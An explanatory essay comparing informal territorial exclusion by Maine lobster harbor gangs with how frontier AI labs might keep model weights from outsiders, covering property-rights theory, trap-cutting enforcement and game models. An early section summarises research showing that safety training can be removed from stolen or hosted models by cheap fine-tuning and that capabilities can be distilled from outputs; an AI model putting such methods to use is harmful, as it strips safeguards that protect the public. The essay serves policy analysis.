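# Informal exclusion in the Maine lobster fishery as a model for restricting access to frontier AI model weights

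## What are model weights, and what does it mean to exclude someone from them?

The Maine lobster fishery is an inshore trap fishery on the northeastern coast of the United States. The state owns the lobster grounds and licenses the people who fish them, but along much of the coast the lobstermen of each harbor have long decided who may set traps nearby. Researchers call such a group a harbor gang. Its members enforce their decisions mainly by cutting the ropes of intruders' traps.

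The few companies that build the most capable AI models, often called frontier labs, want to keep the weights of those models from outsiders. Some weights could be used to do great damage. A closed group of labs might try to keep them from everyone else by its own rules, as the harbor gangs do, with little or no help from the law. Whether that could work depends first on what weights are and what an outsider would have to obtain for the exclusion to fail.

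### The files and their copies

*California SB 53* (2025), a law on large AI developers, defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. BLOOM, an openly published language model from 2022, has 176 billion weights. Weights are stored in ordinary computer files, and anyone with the files and enough computing power can run and alter the model. Copying the files costs almost nothing, even though the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence on AI risk, reports that developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

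Labs do not always keep every copy of the weights on their own premises. To serve customers, they rent specialized chips in the data centers of cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in chip memory, points out that the lab then controls the software but not the machines. The same weights may stay loaded on those machines for millions of requests, so an attacker who reaches the hardware or its connections can watch the same data pass repeatedly and piece the model together from partial captures.

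Governments can hold copies too. In August 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), which does nuclear weapons research for the US government, announced that its Venado supercomputer was running OpenAI's o3 model on a classified network. Keating (2026) reported in the Vox article *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* that an OpenAI representative had brought the weights in locked metal briefcases, with armed security. Van der Weij quotes the passage in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*.

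A lab that sells the use of a model but runs it on its own machines can refuse a customer, monitor requests, filter answers and fix a fault for everyone at once. It loses all of these controls over a copy on somebody else's machine. The safeguards trained into the model are also weak protection. Developers teach a model to refuse dangerous requests by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, and anyone with a copy can reverse this with more fine-tuning. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) collects several demonstrations. Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing. Yang and colleagues did something similar with roughly a hundred examples, and Qi and colleagues found that even harmless training data can weaken the safeguards.

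Those experiments used models that are now old, and developers have since tried to make published weights harder to corrupt. OpenAI reported that adversarially fine-tuned versions of its open gpt-oss models did not reach its high capability thresholds. Removing dangerous material from the training data also works better than adding defenses afterwards, by a factor of ten on one measure in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. But a thief would take a closed model, which is on average more capable and might have none of these protections, and nobody could recall the copy. As of December 2025, there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights, so the danger is inferred from what a thief could do.

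### Four ways to get what a model can do

An outsider may want the weights themselves. They give the most: the whole model, to run without supervision and to change at will.

Most people want only to use the model, which they can do without having the weights, by sending requests through an app or an API (an interface for other programs). Some labs also let customers fine-tune a hosted model, which gives them some of the control they would have with the weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* notes that Zhan and colleagues stripped the protections from a closed model this way. However, the altered model stays on machines that the lab can switch off.

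Distillation means collecting a large number of outputs from one model and training a different model on them, which transfers some of the first model's abilities without copying its weights. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, describes the sequence as capturing outputs, understanding the reasoning behind them and then training another model. The NSA, CISA and FBI, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), call the technique legitimate and useful in AI research, but object to companies that practice it on an industrial scale against the labs' terms of use. They say these companies develop their models much faster and for less money. Labs are in an awkward position because every customer receives the raw material for distillation by using the product.

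Last, an outsider may want the know-how to build a comparable model: the training methods, the code, the data, and experience of what fails. Someone can have either the weights or this know-how without the other. Most developers that publish weights keep their training code and data private, so a person can have a model and little idea how to make the next one. An engineer who changes jobs takes know-how with her but no weights, and a rival team may work out the methods on its own, without taking anything.

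Others can therefore catch up with a lab even if it guards its files perfectly, so exclusion may protect only a short lead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that, at the start of 2026, the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best models with published weights on prominent benchmarks.

### Five rights and four positions

Scholars of property have a vocabulary for exclusion that predates AI and comes largely from fishing. In 1992 the political scientists Schlager and Ostrom, in *Property-Rights Regimes and Natural Resources*, defined a property right as the authority to take particular actions in a specific domain. If one person has a right, someone else has a duty to respect it. They separated five:

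- **Access** is the right to enter a defined physical property.
- **Withdrawal** is the right to take its products, for instance to catch fish.
- **Management** is the right to regulate how users harvest the resource, and to improve it.
- **Exclusion** is the right to decide who has access and how that access may pass to someone else.
- **Alienation** is the right to sell or lease the rights of management and exclusion.

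People use the rights of access and withdrawal day to day. The rights of management, exclusion and alienation carry more power because their holders make or transfer the rules that everyone else fishes under. An exclusion right, for example, gives a fisherman a say in who else may enter the ground, whereas an access right only allows the fisherman to enter.

In fisheries these rights usually pile up in a fixed order, which gives four positions.

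| Position | Rights held | Example from Schlager and Ostrom |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized user | Access and withdrawal | Alaska's salmon and herring fishers hold permits that they can transfer, but a state commission decides how many permits exist |
| Claimant | The above, plus management | Net fishers on Jambudwip, an island in the Bay of Bengal, decide how crews space their nets but cannot turn newcomers away |
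| Proprietor | The above, plus exclusion | Cod-trap fishers in Newfoundland allot trap sites by a lottery that only local fishermen may enter |
| Owner | The above, plus alienation | Lobster fishers in Ascension Bay, Mexico, sell or barter their individual fishing areas to one another |

A subscriber to an AI service fits the first row. *Private and Common Property Rights* (Ostrom, 2000) distinguishes a resource system, such as a fish stock, from the units it yields, such as fish. Here the weights are the system, and the answers are the units the subscriber withdraws. The parallel fails for distillation. Landed lobsters can't be used to make a new fishing ground, but a rival with enough answers can use them to build a second, perhaps poorer, system.

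A lab looks like an owner of its weights because it can use them, change them, deny others access and license them. A harbor gang is only a proprietor, because its members can admit or refuse a newcomer but cannot sell that power.

Rights also differ in who backs them. A right is *de jure* when a government recognizes it and its holder can expect a court to uphold it. It is *de facto* when users define and enforce it among themselves without government recognition. Newfoundland's cod-trap committees have had legally codified boundaries since 1919. In Maine, the law makes every licensed lobsterman an authorized user, but the harbor gangs have also acted as de facto proprietors, so two sets of rights cover the same water and sometimes conflict.

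A de facto right shapes behavior as much as a de jure one as long as nobody challenges it. Schlager and Ostrom describe what can happen after a challenge, using the fishers of Valença, Brazil, who had divided their estuary by type of gear and drew lots for the best spots. They had never needed to keep anyone out, because no one else was interested in fishing there. Then the Brazilian government, without intending to abolish anyone's rights, arranged bank loans for nylon nets. The established fishers did not qualify, but some wealthy people nearby did, and these new owners hired crews with no fishing experience to fish the estuary. People shot fishers and destroyed equipment, the old arrangement collapsed, and the fishers eventually abandoned the overfished estuary.

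### Lobsters and files as kinds of goods

The harbor gangs and the labs also guard different kinds of goods. Economists sort goods by whether they are *rival*, meaning that one person's use leaves less for others, and by how hard it is to keep people from using them. Paul Samuelson worked with two types in 1954, private and public goods. James Buchanan added club goods in 1965, and Vincent and Elinor Ostrom added common-pool resources in 1977. Elinor Ostrom's Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (2009), puts the four types in a table and treats both properties as matters of degree. Her examples include fisheries but not model weights, which also fit in the table.

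| | Rival | Not rival |
|---|---|---|
| **Hard to exclude people** | Common-pool resources: groundwater, forests, lobsters on the sea floor | Public goods: national defense, knowledge, published weights |
| **Easier to exclude people** | Private goods: food, cars, a lobster once someone has landed it | Club goods, which Ostrom calls toll goods: theaters, private clubs, secret weights |

The two groups thus have different reasons to exclude outsiders. Every lobster in an outsider's trap is one that the local men will not catch. A lab whose weights are copied still has the file and can keep running its model, but it loses its lead and its control over what others do with the model. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, the lab could lose years of technological advantage, and a thief could strip the safeguards and redistribute the model at scale. Much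 of the harm from that redistribution would fall on people who have nothing to do with the lab.

Secret weights are a club good, but a single public leak makes them a public good, and the lab cannot undo this. The difficulty of excluding people also depends on who is trying to get the weights. RAND, a US research institute, grades the protection of weights from SL1, which is meant to stop amateurs, to SL5, which is meant to stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

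### What a group of labs could exclude anyone from

A harbor gang defends one ground that all its members fish, so a lobsterman who cuts an intruder's traps protects the whole harbor's catch. AI labs do not normally pool their weights. Each lab trains its own and guards them from everyone else, including the other labs. California's law likewise requires each large developer to publish how it secures its own unreleased weights. Securing one lab's servers does not protect another's, and if several labs have models with the same dangerous ability, an outsider needs only the worst-guarded one.

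So the labs as a group can do less than "exclusion" suggests. They can set and help enforce common rules, such as how well each member must guard its files, whom members will serve, and whether anyone may publish weights above some level of danger. The question is whether rules that the labs make and enforce among themselves could keep dangerous weights from outsiders who do not accept those rules, including foreign states and the labs' own government, and at what point the labs would need a government to back them. Protecting the weights also solves only part of the problem if the other three routes stay open.

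Recent work on AI as a commons mostly starts from sharing rather than exclusion. In *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) sorts collective arrangements by what people hold in common (data, computing power, models, knowledge and evaluation, or energy) and by which of eight functions they perform, such as setting boundaries, monitoring and graduated sanctions. The functions come from Ostrom's studies of lasting fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. An arrangement qualifies only if it pools a resource and lets a defined community decide on access to it under its own rules. A closed group of labs might set its own access rules, but it would not qualify because it would not pool a resource.

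Garrido-Merchán does allow for refusing access. The scheme counts weights as a club good if a developer gives them only to approved parties under contract, and Garrido-Merchán accepts that a community may rightly restrict the use of what it holds, as Indigenous peoples do with data about themselves. But most of the cases are data cooperatives, public supercomputers and openly published models. Their members want to share a resource more widely and need rules to keep it in good order, while the labs would need rules for withholding one.

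## How do Maine's lobster harbors keep outsiders out?

No court enforces the right of Maine's harbor gangs, the groups of lobstermen who fish from the same harbor, to exclude outsiders, so they depend on what their members can see and do on the water. Most of what people outside the fishery know about the practice comes from James Acheson, an anthropologist at the University of Maine. In *Territories of the Lobstermen* (1972), Acheson recalled growing up inland in Maine, only vaguely aware that lobstermen had territories, until he found evidence of the rules and began to study them systematically. He used the term "harbor gangs" in his 1988 book, *The Lobster Gangs of Maine*, but the men rarely use it and more often say "the Monhegan boys", for example, after the harbor they fish from.

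Journalists and lobstermen have since described much the same customs. But they mostly write about fights, so their accounts probably make the coast sound more violent than it usually is.

### A license and a harbor

Officially, a state license lets its holder set lobster traps almost anywhere, as *The Christian Science Monitor*'s *Backstory* noted in 2006. The state also limits how many traps each person may set and checks for violations. *Maine lobsterman forfeits excess traps after officials hide tracking devices* (Martin, 2026) describes a man whom officials accused of fishing 17 traps over the limit of 800.

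In practice, a newcomer needs more than a license to fish for lobster. According to Acheson's *Capturing the Commons*, the people who fish from a harbor also have to admit him, and he can then fish only in their traditional territory.

The gangs have as few as eight boats and rarely as many as 50 (Waring and Acheson, 2017, *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine*). Most members live in one harbor town and come from families with long histories there. They keep their radios on a common channel and turn to each other in an emergency. They also compete hard. A member who catches a lot of lobsters is called a "highliner" and has more say in the gang. One who catches few is called a "dub", and the others often joke about him. People from neighboring harbors often think poorly of one another and have little friendly contact.

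A territory usually covers about 100 square miles or less. It is worth defending because lobsters mostly stay in one area. Wilson, Acheson and Johnson (2013), in *The cost of useful knowledge and collective action in three fisheries*, cite work from the 1950s in which most released lobsters were later found within two miles of where they were released, although larger and older ones may travel much farther. A gang that keeps other boats away can therefore expect to catch many of the lobsters it has saved.

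Little is recorded about how the territories began. Before 1900, according to Waring and Acheson, lobstermen worked from small boats without engines, and a man or a few relatives fished the shallows beside their own land. People commonly believed that owning the shore gave them a right to the water in front of it. As more people took up lobstering, nobody could hold a patch alone, and the men of a harbor began to defend a larger area together. In the 1920s engines let them range farther, and neighboring gangs fought over the boundaries between their waters.

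### A newcomer at Matinicus

Matinicus is a small island about 20 miles off the Maine coast, with 39 lobstermen and a reputation for treating strangers badly. Hansen's *Steamed*, an article for Outside magazine, describes what happened there to Alan Miller, a lobsterman from Spruce Head on the mainland.

Miller had a license. In 2000 he began dating a woman from Matinicus, whom he later married, and the island's men started to debate what to do about him. They discussed such matters in the one-room schoolhouse or the church basement. A sheet of paper from a June 2003 meeting lists three other people who wanted to fish around the island, with a yes or no for everyone to circle. Such votes had no legal force. The islanders eventually decided against Miller and let him know he was not welcome.

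According to Waring and Acheson, the person who usually gets in comes from a local family, has relatives and experience in the business, began as a teenager with a few traps, and is willing to support the local norms. Starting small probably helps because a boy with a few traps takes little from the others while they find out how he behaves. A gang treats a newcomer more roughly if he has a source of income besides fishing and begins with many traps, and it may never accept him.

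Miller had some of this in his favor. He was an experienced lobsterman, he owned a house on the island, and his father-in-law had fished there for decades. But he lived on the mainland. One islander told Hansen that the community could survive only if everyone who fished around Matinicus lived there all year, and that Miller's house was not even winterized. Miller was also wealthy, and other lobstermen alleged that he had made his money by using a legal loophole to fish two boats.

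One rejected applicant's father-in-law thought the refusal unfair. He said that a home on the island and a family connection had always been enough, and that the others seemed to have changed the rule. Since nobody writes the conditions down, a harbor gang can change them whenever it likes, and the applicant has nobody to appeal to.

About June 2009 Miller went ahead anyway. He set 400 traps in Matinicus waters, worth $20,000.

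### Spotting a stranger's traps

A rope connects each lobster trap on the sea floor to a buoy on the surface. Each lobsterman paints his buoys in his own pattern of colors, which he registers with the state. Anyone who passes a buoy can tell whose trap is underneath, so a harbor's lobstermen can identify an outsider who sets traps in their water.

A harbor gang can spot outsiders without sending out patrols, because its members spend their working lives crossing the same small body of water and have a selfish reason to look at every buoy. Lobsters seldom stay in one place for more than a few weeks, so most of the skill is in finding them. Wilson, Acheson and Johnson explain that a lobsterman learns a good deal by watching where the others have their traps and how they are moving them. A lobsterman who does this every day will soon notice a buoy with unfamiliar colors.

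A lobsterman also has to know where the boundaries are. Older lobstermen passed them on by word of mouth, such as a course from a certain shoal toward a certain lighthouse. Many now store them as GPS coordinates. Lobstermen tolerate a lot of crowding within the boundaries, and Hansen found that competitors would set buoys within ten feet of each other without trouble. A lobsterman from Boothbay who crossed into the area that South Bristol claimed could expect less tolerance.

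Lobstermen leave their traps unattended, so anyone with a boat and a knife can cut them loose. An intruder's traps identify him to the local fishermen he is competing with and leave his property within their reach, while they can come and go unseen in the fog. A thief who copies model weights leaves nothing comparable behind.

### From a warning to a knife

The response normally begins with someone telling the man that he is over the line. His neighbors may also turn cold, which is a real loss because lobstermen depend on each other for news of the lobsters and help with a broken engine. In Daily Kos' *Lobster Tales Squished Traps*, a lobster fisherman recalls that he first understood he was unwelcome when a former close friend began dumping traps so close to his that the lines kept tangling. The friend would then cut the fisherman's line to free the gear and retie it with a hard knot.

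The next step is to leave a sign on the intruder's gear. On Matinicus, according to The Christian Science Monitor, men tie half hitches around the tail of a strange buoy so that it floats at an odd angle. Elsewhere an intruder may find a threatening note in a bottle. Another common message, according to the trade magazine National Fisherman, is to empty a man's traps and leave the doors open. He loses little, but he learns that somebody has noticed him and could easily have done worse.

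If the outsider stays, he starts losing traps. Someone cuts off the buoy, the rope sinks, and the trap is lost on the bottom. Each of Miller's traps was worth about $50, and a lost trap also brings in no more income. Sometimes people smash the traps with a sledgehammer or cut them up with a chainsaw. In extreme cases, people have burned docks and sunk boats, but a gang rarely needs to go that far to get rid of one man.

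An intruder is usually fishing legally, because he has a license and owns his traps, but cutting them is a crime. The cutter has reason to avoid being seen, because the state could prosecute him and the victim could damage his gear in return.

### Who decides and who takes the risk

In most harbors, nobody has formal authority to order an attack. Members generally follow the lead of the best and most magnanimous lobsterman among them, as Hansen puts it. The magazine VQR describes a group of seven, some of them relatives, who claim the sea bottom off the south shore of Isle au Haut. People in nearby Stonington whisper that one of the seven is the leader.

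Island gangs are more organized. Their members talk often and agree on a joint defense strategy. Waring and Acheson know of at least two islands that hold frequent formal meetings, where the men decide, among other things, who will repel intruders. The paper from Matinicus includes a complaint that men from Criehaven, a neighboring island, were pushing the line, and the question "who is really going to do what?"

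A lobsterman who cuts an outsider's traps to defend the harbor's territory risks prosecution, a beating and the loss of his own gear, while everyone in the harbor benefits. Each member would therefore do best to let someone else do it. Waring and Acheson found that small, well-organized teams within the harbor gang usually do the work, which spreads the risk over several people but not equally across the gang. Older men with high prestige often leave the dangerous part to younger, "wilder" members, and also get better access to the preferred fishing spots.

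### Retaliation and the police

Two weeks after Miller set his traps, he found that someone had cut about half of them loose. He heard a rumor that two stepbrothers from the island had done it under cover of fog. The stepbrothers then reportedly found some 400 of their own traps cut, and suspected him. On July 20 they waited for Miller at the island's wharf and shouted accusations at him. His wife arrived with a shotgun, and his father-in-law fired a revolver, leaving one of the stepbrothers partly paralyzed. Hansen said it was the first time in memory that anyone had pulled a trigger in such a dispute.

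Lobstermen usually stop well short of this. The early warnings give an intruder several chances to move his traps before he has lost much. Everyone involved also has hundreds of unguarded traps, so a man who starts a cutting war with someone nearby risks his own living. The saying "What happens on the water stays on the water" reflects a custom of keeping the fight at sea.

Secrecy only partly prevents revenge. A victim who cannot tell who cut his traps may do nothing, but he may also guess, as both sides did at Matinicus. The same fisherman describes a cruder method in Daily Kos' *Lobster Tales*. A man who has lost gear is expected to cut the buoys of the person he suspects and of other fishermen nearby, on the theory that they will know the culprit and stop him for their own sake. This is one man's account, and he adds that he has never cut a buoy in 16 years of fishing on his own. If others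 do follow the custom, it makes neighbors responsible for policing each other, but it also drags uninvolved people into the quarrel.

Disputes sometimes escalate beyond all of these limits. In 1993, so many people were cutting traps in Portland Harbor that the harbor was placed under a 90-day emergency curfew, according to the student magazine Brown Political Review.

Few intruders who lose their traps call the police, even though the law is on their side. The Christian Science Monitor's *Ace Reporter Covers The Lobster Wars*, a 1989 column, recalled a 1928 feud over the waters around Major Razor Island, in which state wardens tried to sort things out but found the men hard to pin down. It also said that lobstermen are not the kind to bring their problems into court. Many victims have probably cut a few traps themselves, and a newcomer who still hopes to be accepted can hardly have his future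 neighbors arrested.

Evidence is also hard to find. Miller called the Marine Patrol, the state's fisheries police, on the morning of the shooting. The best plan they could come up with was to hide an officer below deck on Miller's boat in the hope of overhearing a threat or a confession. But complaints can lead to charges. After a lobsterman from Stockton Springs reported that someone was repeatedly cutting his lines in Penobscot Bay, the state charged four lobstermen with molesting gear, according to National Fisherman.

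Harbor gangs break the law each time they cut an outsider's trap lines to defend their territory, and they can keep doing it only because the victims mostly don't report it.

### Two kinds of territory

Acheson found that harbors hold territory in two ways. In a **nucleated territory**, fishermen feel strongly about the ground near the harbor mouth and less strongly about ground farther out. In a **perimeter-defended territory**, they feel strongly about the whole area, up to an outer boundary they know to the yard.

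| | Nucleated | Perimeter-defended |
|---|---|---|
| Where | Most mainland harbors | Mostly islands, and a few mainland harbors in Penobscot Bay |
| Boundary | Firm near the harbor, vaguer with distance | Sharp, and defended along its whole length |
| Entry | Easier; most gangs include men who were once outsiders | Much harder; some islands require the family to own land there |
| Mixing | Boats from different harbors share the outer grounds | Little or none |
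| Group | Often larger and looser | Smaller, more isolated and more cohesive |

A nucleated gang gives up some of its outer ground to avoid having to defend it. A boundary far from home is expensive to watch because boats burn fuel getting there, and the ground may not be good enough to be worth fighting over. Waring and Acheson say that gangs also weigh the expense and the quality of the ground when deciding whether to invade someone else's water.

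The softer boundary is easier to push. Around 1960, fishermen from the upper part of Muscongus Bay began setting traps in the fall and winter at the mouth of the bay, where men from New Harbor and Round Pond usually fished. Both sides cut traps for years, but the upper-bay men kept coming, and the outer bay gradually became a mixed area. Most invasions may not be as successful, but determined outsiders can evidently win if they accept losses for long enough.

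Island gangs defend their boundaries more strictly than mainland gangs, and with fewer men. Hansen estimated that Matinicus had 39 lobstermen for a boundary that might have had 390 defenders elsewhere. They made up part of the difference by frightening outsiders. Clayton Philbrook, an islander, explained that every outside lobsterman had to believe Matinicus men would cut his lines, so the island's exaggerated reputation for piracy was useful. The islanders also live close together, know one another's families and can agree on a plan, which is harder in a large mainland harbor. The stricter boundaries may also increase catches and income.

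Neither type of territory traditionally extended far out to sea, where the sense of ownership was weak or absent and people from several harbors fished the same grounds. That has begun to change as larger boats go farther from the coast. Cardoso (2020), in *The lobster gangs of Maine in a changing fishery*, interviewed lobstermen from around Mount Desert Island and found a new sense of territory in the deep water, although these fishermen were still willing to share the grounds with captains from other harbors.

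### A simulation of how the groups form

Wilson, Yan and Wilson (2007), in *The precursors of governance in the Maine lobster fishery*, used a computer simulation to try to explain why men who compete for the same lobsters form groups. They also tried to explain why a lobsterman would leave a neighbor's traps alone but cut a stranger's, when both are taking lobsters he could have caught.

The simulated fishers compete to find lobsters first, and they can also cut each other's traps. Each fisher repeatedly decides where to place his traps and whether to cut someone else's.

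The researchers used a learning classifier system, a method from the computer scientist John Holland, in which each simulated fisher has a collection of if-then rules. A hypothetical example is "if a stranger's traps are next to mine, cut them". When a rule leads to a good result, the fisher becomes more likely to use it again, and rules that work badly fall out of use. The fishers learn their strategies without being told which is best, as they all adapt to the lobsters and to each other.

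Both forms of competition bring the same fishers together repeatedly, and they settle into fairly small groups. They learn to avoid harming their neighbors but don't show the same restraint toward fishers from elsewhere, probably because a neighbor will still be there tomorrow and can cut their traps in return or share useful information about where the lobsters are. A stranger is less able to do either. Each group ends up working within well-defined boundaries, and its members exchange information often and depend on each other's continued restraint to make a living.

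The simulated fishers form something like a harbor gang without anyone planning to. Self-interest and frequent contact are enough, even if the fishers don't like each other or care about the lobsters. If this is right, adopting the gangs' rules would not be enough for a group such as AI labs. Its members would also need their own reasons to show each other restraint.

The researchers compared the simulation with records from real boats. *Agent-Based Modeling with Classifier System* (Yan 2007), the dissertation behind the model, reports that these records cover 988,000 trap placements by 44 fishers in the Gulf of Maine. The simulated patterns in space, time and behavior matched the observed ones well.

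This is good evidence that the mechanism could produce the pattern, but weaker evidence that it did. It covers only 44 fishers, while Maine had roughly 6,000 lobster boats in 2013, and other motives might lead people to put their traps in the same places. Trap placements are also better evidence of where people fish than of why they don't cut a neighbor's rope.

A comparison with other fisheries supports the idea that information matters. Wilson, Acheson and Johnson argue that small groups form when knowledge of the fishing ground is valuable, local and quickly out of date. A lobsterman who leaves his ground for a while has to relearn it when he returns, so he does better to stay near home and keep talking to the same people. Territories strengthen this incentive, since he can expect trouble if he fishes elsewhere.

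Maine's sea urchin divers worked in quite different conditions from those of its lobster fishers. When the urchin fishery boomed after 1987, urchins were so plentiful that a diver needed little knowledge and could leave a place for a month without losing much. After urchins became scarce, another diver might strip a good patch the day after he left it. He gained little by sharing what he knew in either period. The divers moved from port to port and formed few lasting groups, although many people in the same coastal towns also fished for lobster.

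The 2007 simulation explains restraint among neighbors better than organized defense. A simulated fisher cuts traps for himself, whereas a Matinicus man may go out because a meeting chose him. Wilson, Yan and Wilson describe the groups as a foundation for collective agreements, which fishers still have to make afterwards. Waring and Acheson suggest that some of those agreements spread when gangs compete for ground and the less successful ones copy the customs of the more successful. They found similar customs in many harbors, as one would expect if gangs copied each other, but they had no direct evidence of copying.

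## How well did the lobster system work, and what weakened it?

The best evidence that defending a territory paid off comes from the 1970s, when Acheson and the economist James Wilson compared three lobster grounds whose boundaries the local men defended well with three adjoining grounds that outsiders could enter fairly freely. Acheson published some of the results in *The lobster fiefs* (1975), and Wilson published more in 1977. Schlager and Ostrom later brought the figures together.

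| | Defended grounds | Undefended grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Boats per square mile | Fewer | More |
| Lobsters per trap hauled | 60 percent more | |
| Density of the lobster stock | 22 to 50 percent higher, depending on the time of year | |
| Catch through the year | Fairly steady | High from August to December, then a steep fall |
| Average yearly income | $22,929 | $16,449 |

The timing of the catch probably explains part of the difference in income. From about August, many lobsters molt and reach legal size. On an open ground, a fisherman who leaves a lobster on the bottom will probably lose it to somebody else, so everyone rushes to catch them before the end of the year. On a defended ground, he can wait for a better price with less risk of losing his catch to others. The fishermen of Monhegan Island, who guard their whole boundary, fished only from January to late June, when lobsters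 sold for the most.

The income gap is large, at about 39 percent, but Wilson reported it tentatively. The averages cover only 27 fishermen, four or five for each ground, so one very successful man could shift the figure. The grounds were also not assigned at random. The gangs that defend their boundaries are mostly small island groups, and they may differ from their neighbors in skill, distance from good water, or the months they fish. Causation may also run the other way, since a rich ground is more worth defending. Comparing adjoining grounds removes some of these differences, because the water and the lobsters are probably similar, but it leaves only three pairs.

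Stock density is better evidence than catch per trap that the defended grounds held more lobsters, because catch per trap rises whenever there are fewer traps, even if the stock hasn't grown. Nobody counted what the excluded men lost. If ten people divide a catch that fifteen would otherwise have shared, each of the ten earns more without any gain overall. A harbor gang can call that a success, but a group of labs that wanted to protect the public from dangerous weights could not judge itself by its members' incomes.

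Maine's lobster boom came long after territorial boundaries had softened along much of the coast, so something else must have caused most of it. *Evolution of the Maine Lobster Co-management Law* (Acheson, Stockwell and Wilson, 2000) puts the catch at about 20 million pounds a year for most of the period after 1947, and above 30 million from 1989. By 2015 it was more than 120 million pounds, according to New England Public Media (2018). This timing does not fit well with the claim in Brown Political Review's *Surf and Turf* that lobstermen's territorial habits prevented the commercial extinction of the Maine lobster.

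Warmer water in the Gulf of Maine has helped lobsters, and many scientists and fishermen also credit the state's conservation laws. Under one law, a lobsterman who catches a female with eggs can cut a V-shaped notch in her tail and throw her back. Nobody may keep her after that, no matter which harbor's water she is caught in.

The case is stronger that exclusion helped some small groups restrain themselves. As Acheson (2011) explains, people have little reason to hold back if newcomers can take whatever they save. Lobstermen had long competed by setting more and more traps, which raised everyone's costs without increasing the number of lobsters. Seventeen successive legislatures considered a statewide trap limit but failed to agree on one. In the 1970s, lobstermen on four islands stopped waiting for the state and set their own limits. Waring and Acheson note that all four islands were already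 defending their whole boundary. The three with smaller gangs set limits more easily than Swans Island did, while the larger and looser mainland gangs failed to set any.

### Motors and the open water

According to Schlager and Ostrom, before 1920 lobstermen along the entire coast fished only their own harbor's grounds. How long this had lasted is uncertain. Then lobstermen began to put motors in their boats, which let them go farther and fish in worse weather.

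The motors mattered most in southern Maine, where the coast is deeply indented. Men who lived far up the bays had fished only in summer, when lobsters were active in the warm shallows. With a motor they could reach open water and fish for much more of the year, and they needed the extra income because motors were expensive. But respecting the old lines would have confined them to small territories near home.

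At first, the men of the outer harbors cut the bay men's traps. But keeping them out for good would have taken a full-scale war, and the outer-harbor men expected more incursions even if they won. They decided it was "better to mix than fight", in Acheson's phrase. The conflict in Muscongus Bay around 1960 ended in much the same way.

Northern Maine has fewer bays, and its harbors tend to face the open sea, so fewer men were shut in and the traditional territories already included open water. Some villages there kept control of their grounds and of how many people fished them. Both parts of the coast got motors, but motors broke the boundaries only where they gave outsiders a lot to gain.

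Better boats have also let fishermen claim new territory far offshore. According to *Capturing the Commons*, people who find a good spot there occupy it for a long time before they start to defend it, probably as their predecessors did near shore in the 19th century. In describing a project on the offshore grounds led by Chris Petersen of the College of the Atlantic, Maine Sea Grant warns that better gear, boats and navigation are bringing more people into the fishery, which can strain existing agreements about territory.

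### When it pays to defend

Acheson and Gardner (2005), in *Spatial Strategies and Territoriality in the Maine Lobster Industry*, modeled this history as a game in which one group of fishermen decides whether to invade and another decides whether to defend. In the game's Nash equilibrium, neither group can gain by changing only its own choice. The equilibrium changed as conditions did over the 20th century, and the informal system went through three stages.

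A much simpler calculation gives the idea. Suppose that a harbor earns *V* a year from its ground if it fishes alone and *S* if it shares. Defense costs *D* a year, including fuel, lost fishing time, traps lost to revenge and the risk of prosecution. The harbor does better to defend only if

*V* − *D* > *S*.

If the ground is worth $100,000 a year to the harbor's lobstermen when they fish it alone and $70,000 when they share it, defending it is worth spending up to $30,000 a year. If defense would cost more than that, they should let the others in, even if they could keep them out.

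The outsiders make their own calculation. They gain *G* from the new ground, pay *T* to travel there and expect to lose *L* in cut traps, so they invade if

*G* > *T* + *L*.

A motor lowers *T*, and it raises *G* by adding months to the season. To discourage the outsiders again, the defenders have to increase *L* by cutting more traps, which also increases *D*. At some point *D* exceeds *V* − *S* and sharing becomes the better choice.

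An earlier article on the same game, *Strategies, Conflict, and the Emergence of Territoriality* (2004), lists what moves the outcome:

- how concentrated the lobsters are, and changes in their environment
- better technology and the cost of transport
- the cost of watching for strange traps
- how well each side can organize a group to attack or defend
- better law enforcement.

Stronger policing works against the gangs because their main weapon, cutting traps, is a crime. If wardens catch more trap-cutters, defending territory becomes riskier and an invader can expect to lose less gear. A gang gains from stronger policing only if the police also enforce its boundary.

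A model with so many adjustable quantities can fit a known history fairly easily, so its fit to three past stages is only modest support. But the reasoning matches the difference between the northern and southern coasts. It also explains how exclusion can end without a defeat, since the defenders may still believe the ground is theirs but find that it is no longer worth defending. A group of labs would have to reconsider whether its own defenses were worth maintaining each time attacks became easier.

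### The state begins to guard the lines

Some islands asked the state to help defend their territory. The men of Monhegan persuaded the legislature to forbid fishing in "Monhegan waters" from June 25 to January 1. The ban applied to them too, but they preferred to fish during the other half of the year. Schlager and Ostrom point out that by naming those waters in a law, the legislature recognized that the territory existed. State officers guarded it during the closed months, and the islanders guarded it for the rest of the year.

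By 1984, Swans Island lobstermen were adding traps to compete with each other, and mainland boats were moving into their territory. At the islanders' request, the state's commissioner of marine resources made the territory an official conservation zone that year, closed it to mainland fishermen and set a low trap limit. The islanders later fished 475 traps each. Waring and Acheson report good evidence that this reduced their costs and raised their incomes.

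Monhegan got a similar zone after a conflict with mainlanders in which a lot of gear was destroyed and a Monhegan boat was sunk. Waring and Acheson date the law to 1998, although *Capturing the Commons* gives 1995. The law kept other harbors' boats at least two miles from the island and required a strict trap limit, a short season and an apprenticeship for newcomers. In both cases the islanders accepted much tighter rules than the rest of the state had in return for wardens who would keep outsiders away. Isle au Haut asked for a zone in 2002 but did not get one.

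The Lobster Zone Management Law of 1995 divided most of the coast into seven zones, each with a council elected by license holders. A council could propose limits on traps, traps per line and fishing hours. If two-thirds of the voters approved a proposal and the commissioner found it reasonable, it became a state regulation that wardens enforced. The law also capped each person at 1,200 traps, introduced tags identifying each trap's owner, and required new entrants to serve an apprenticeship.

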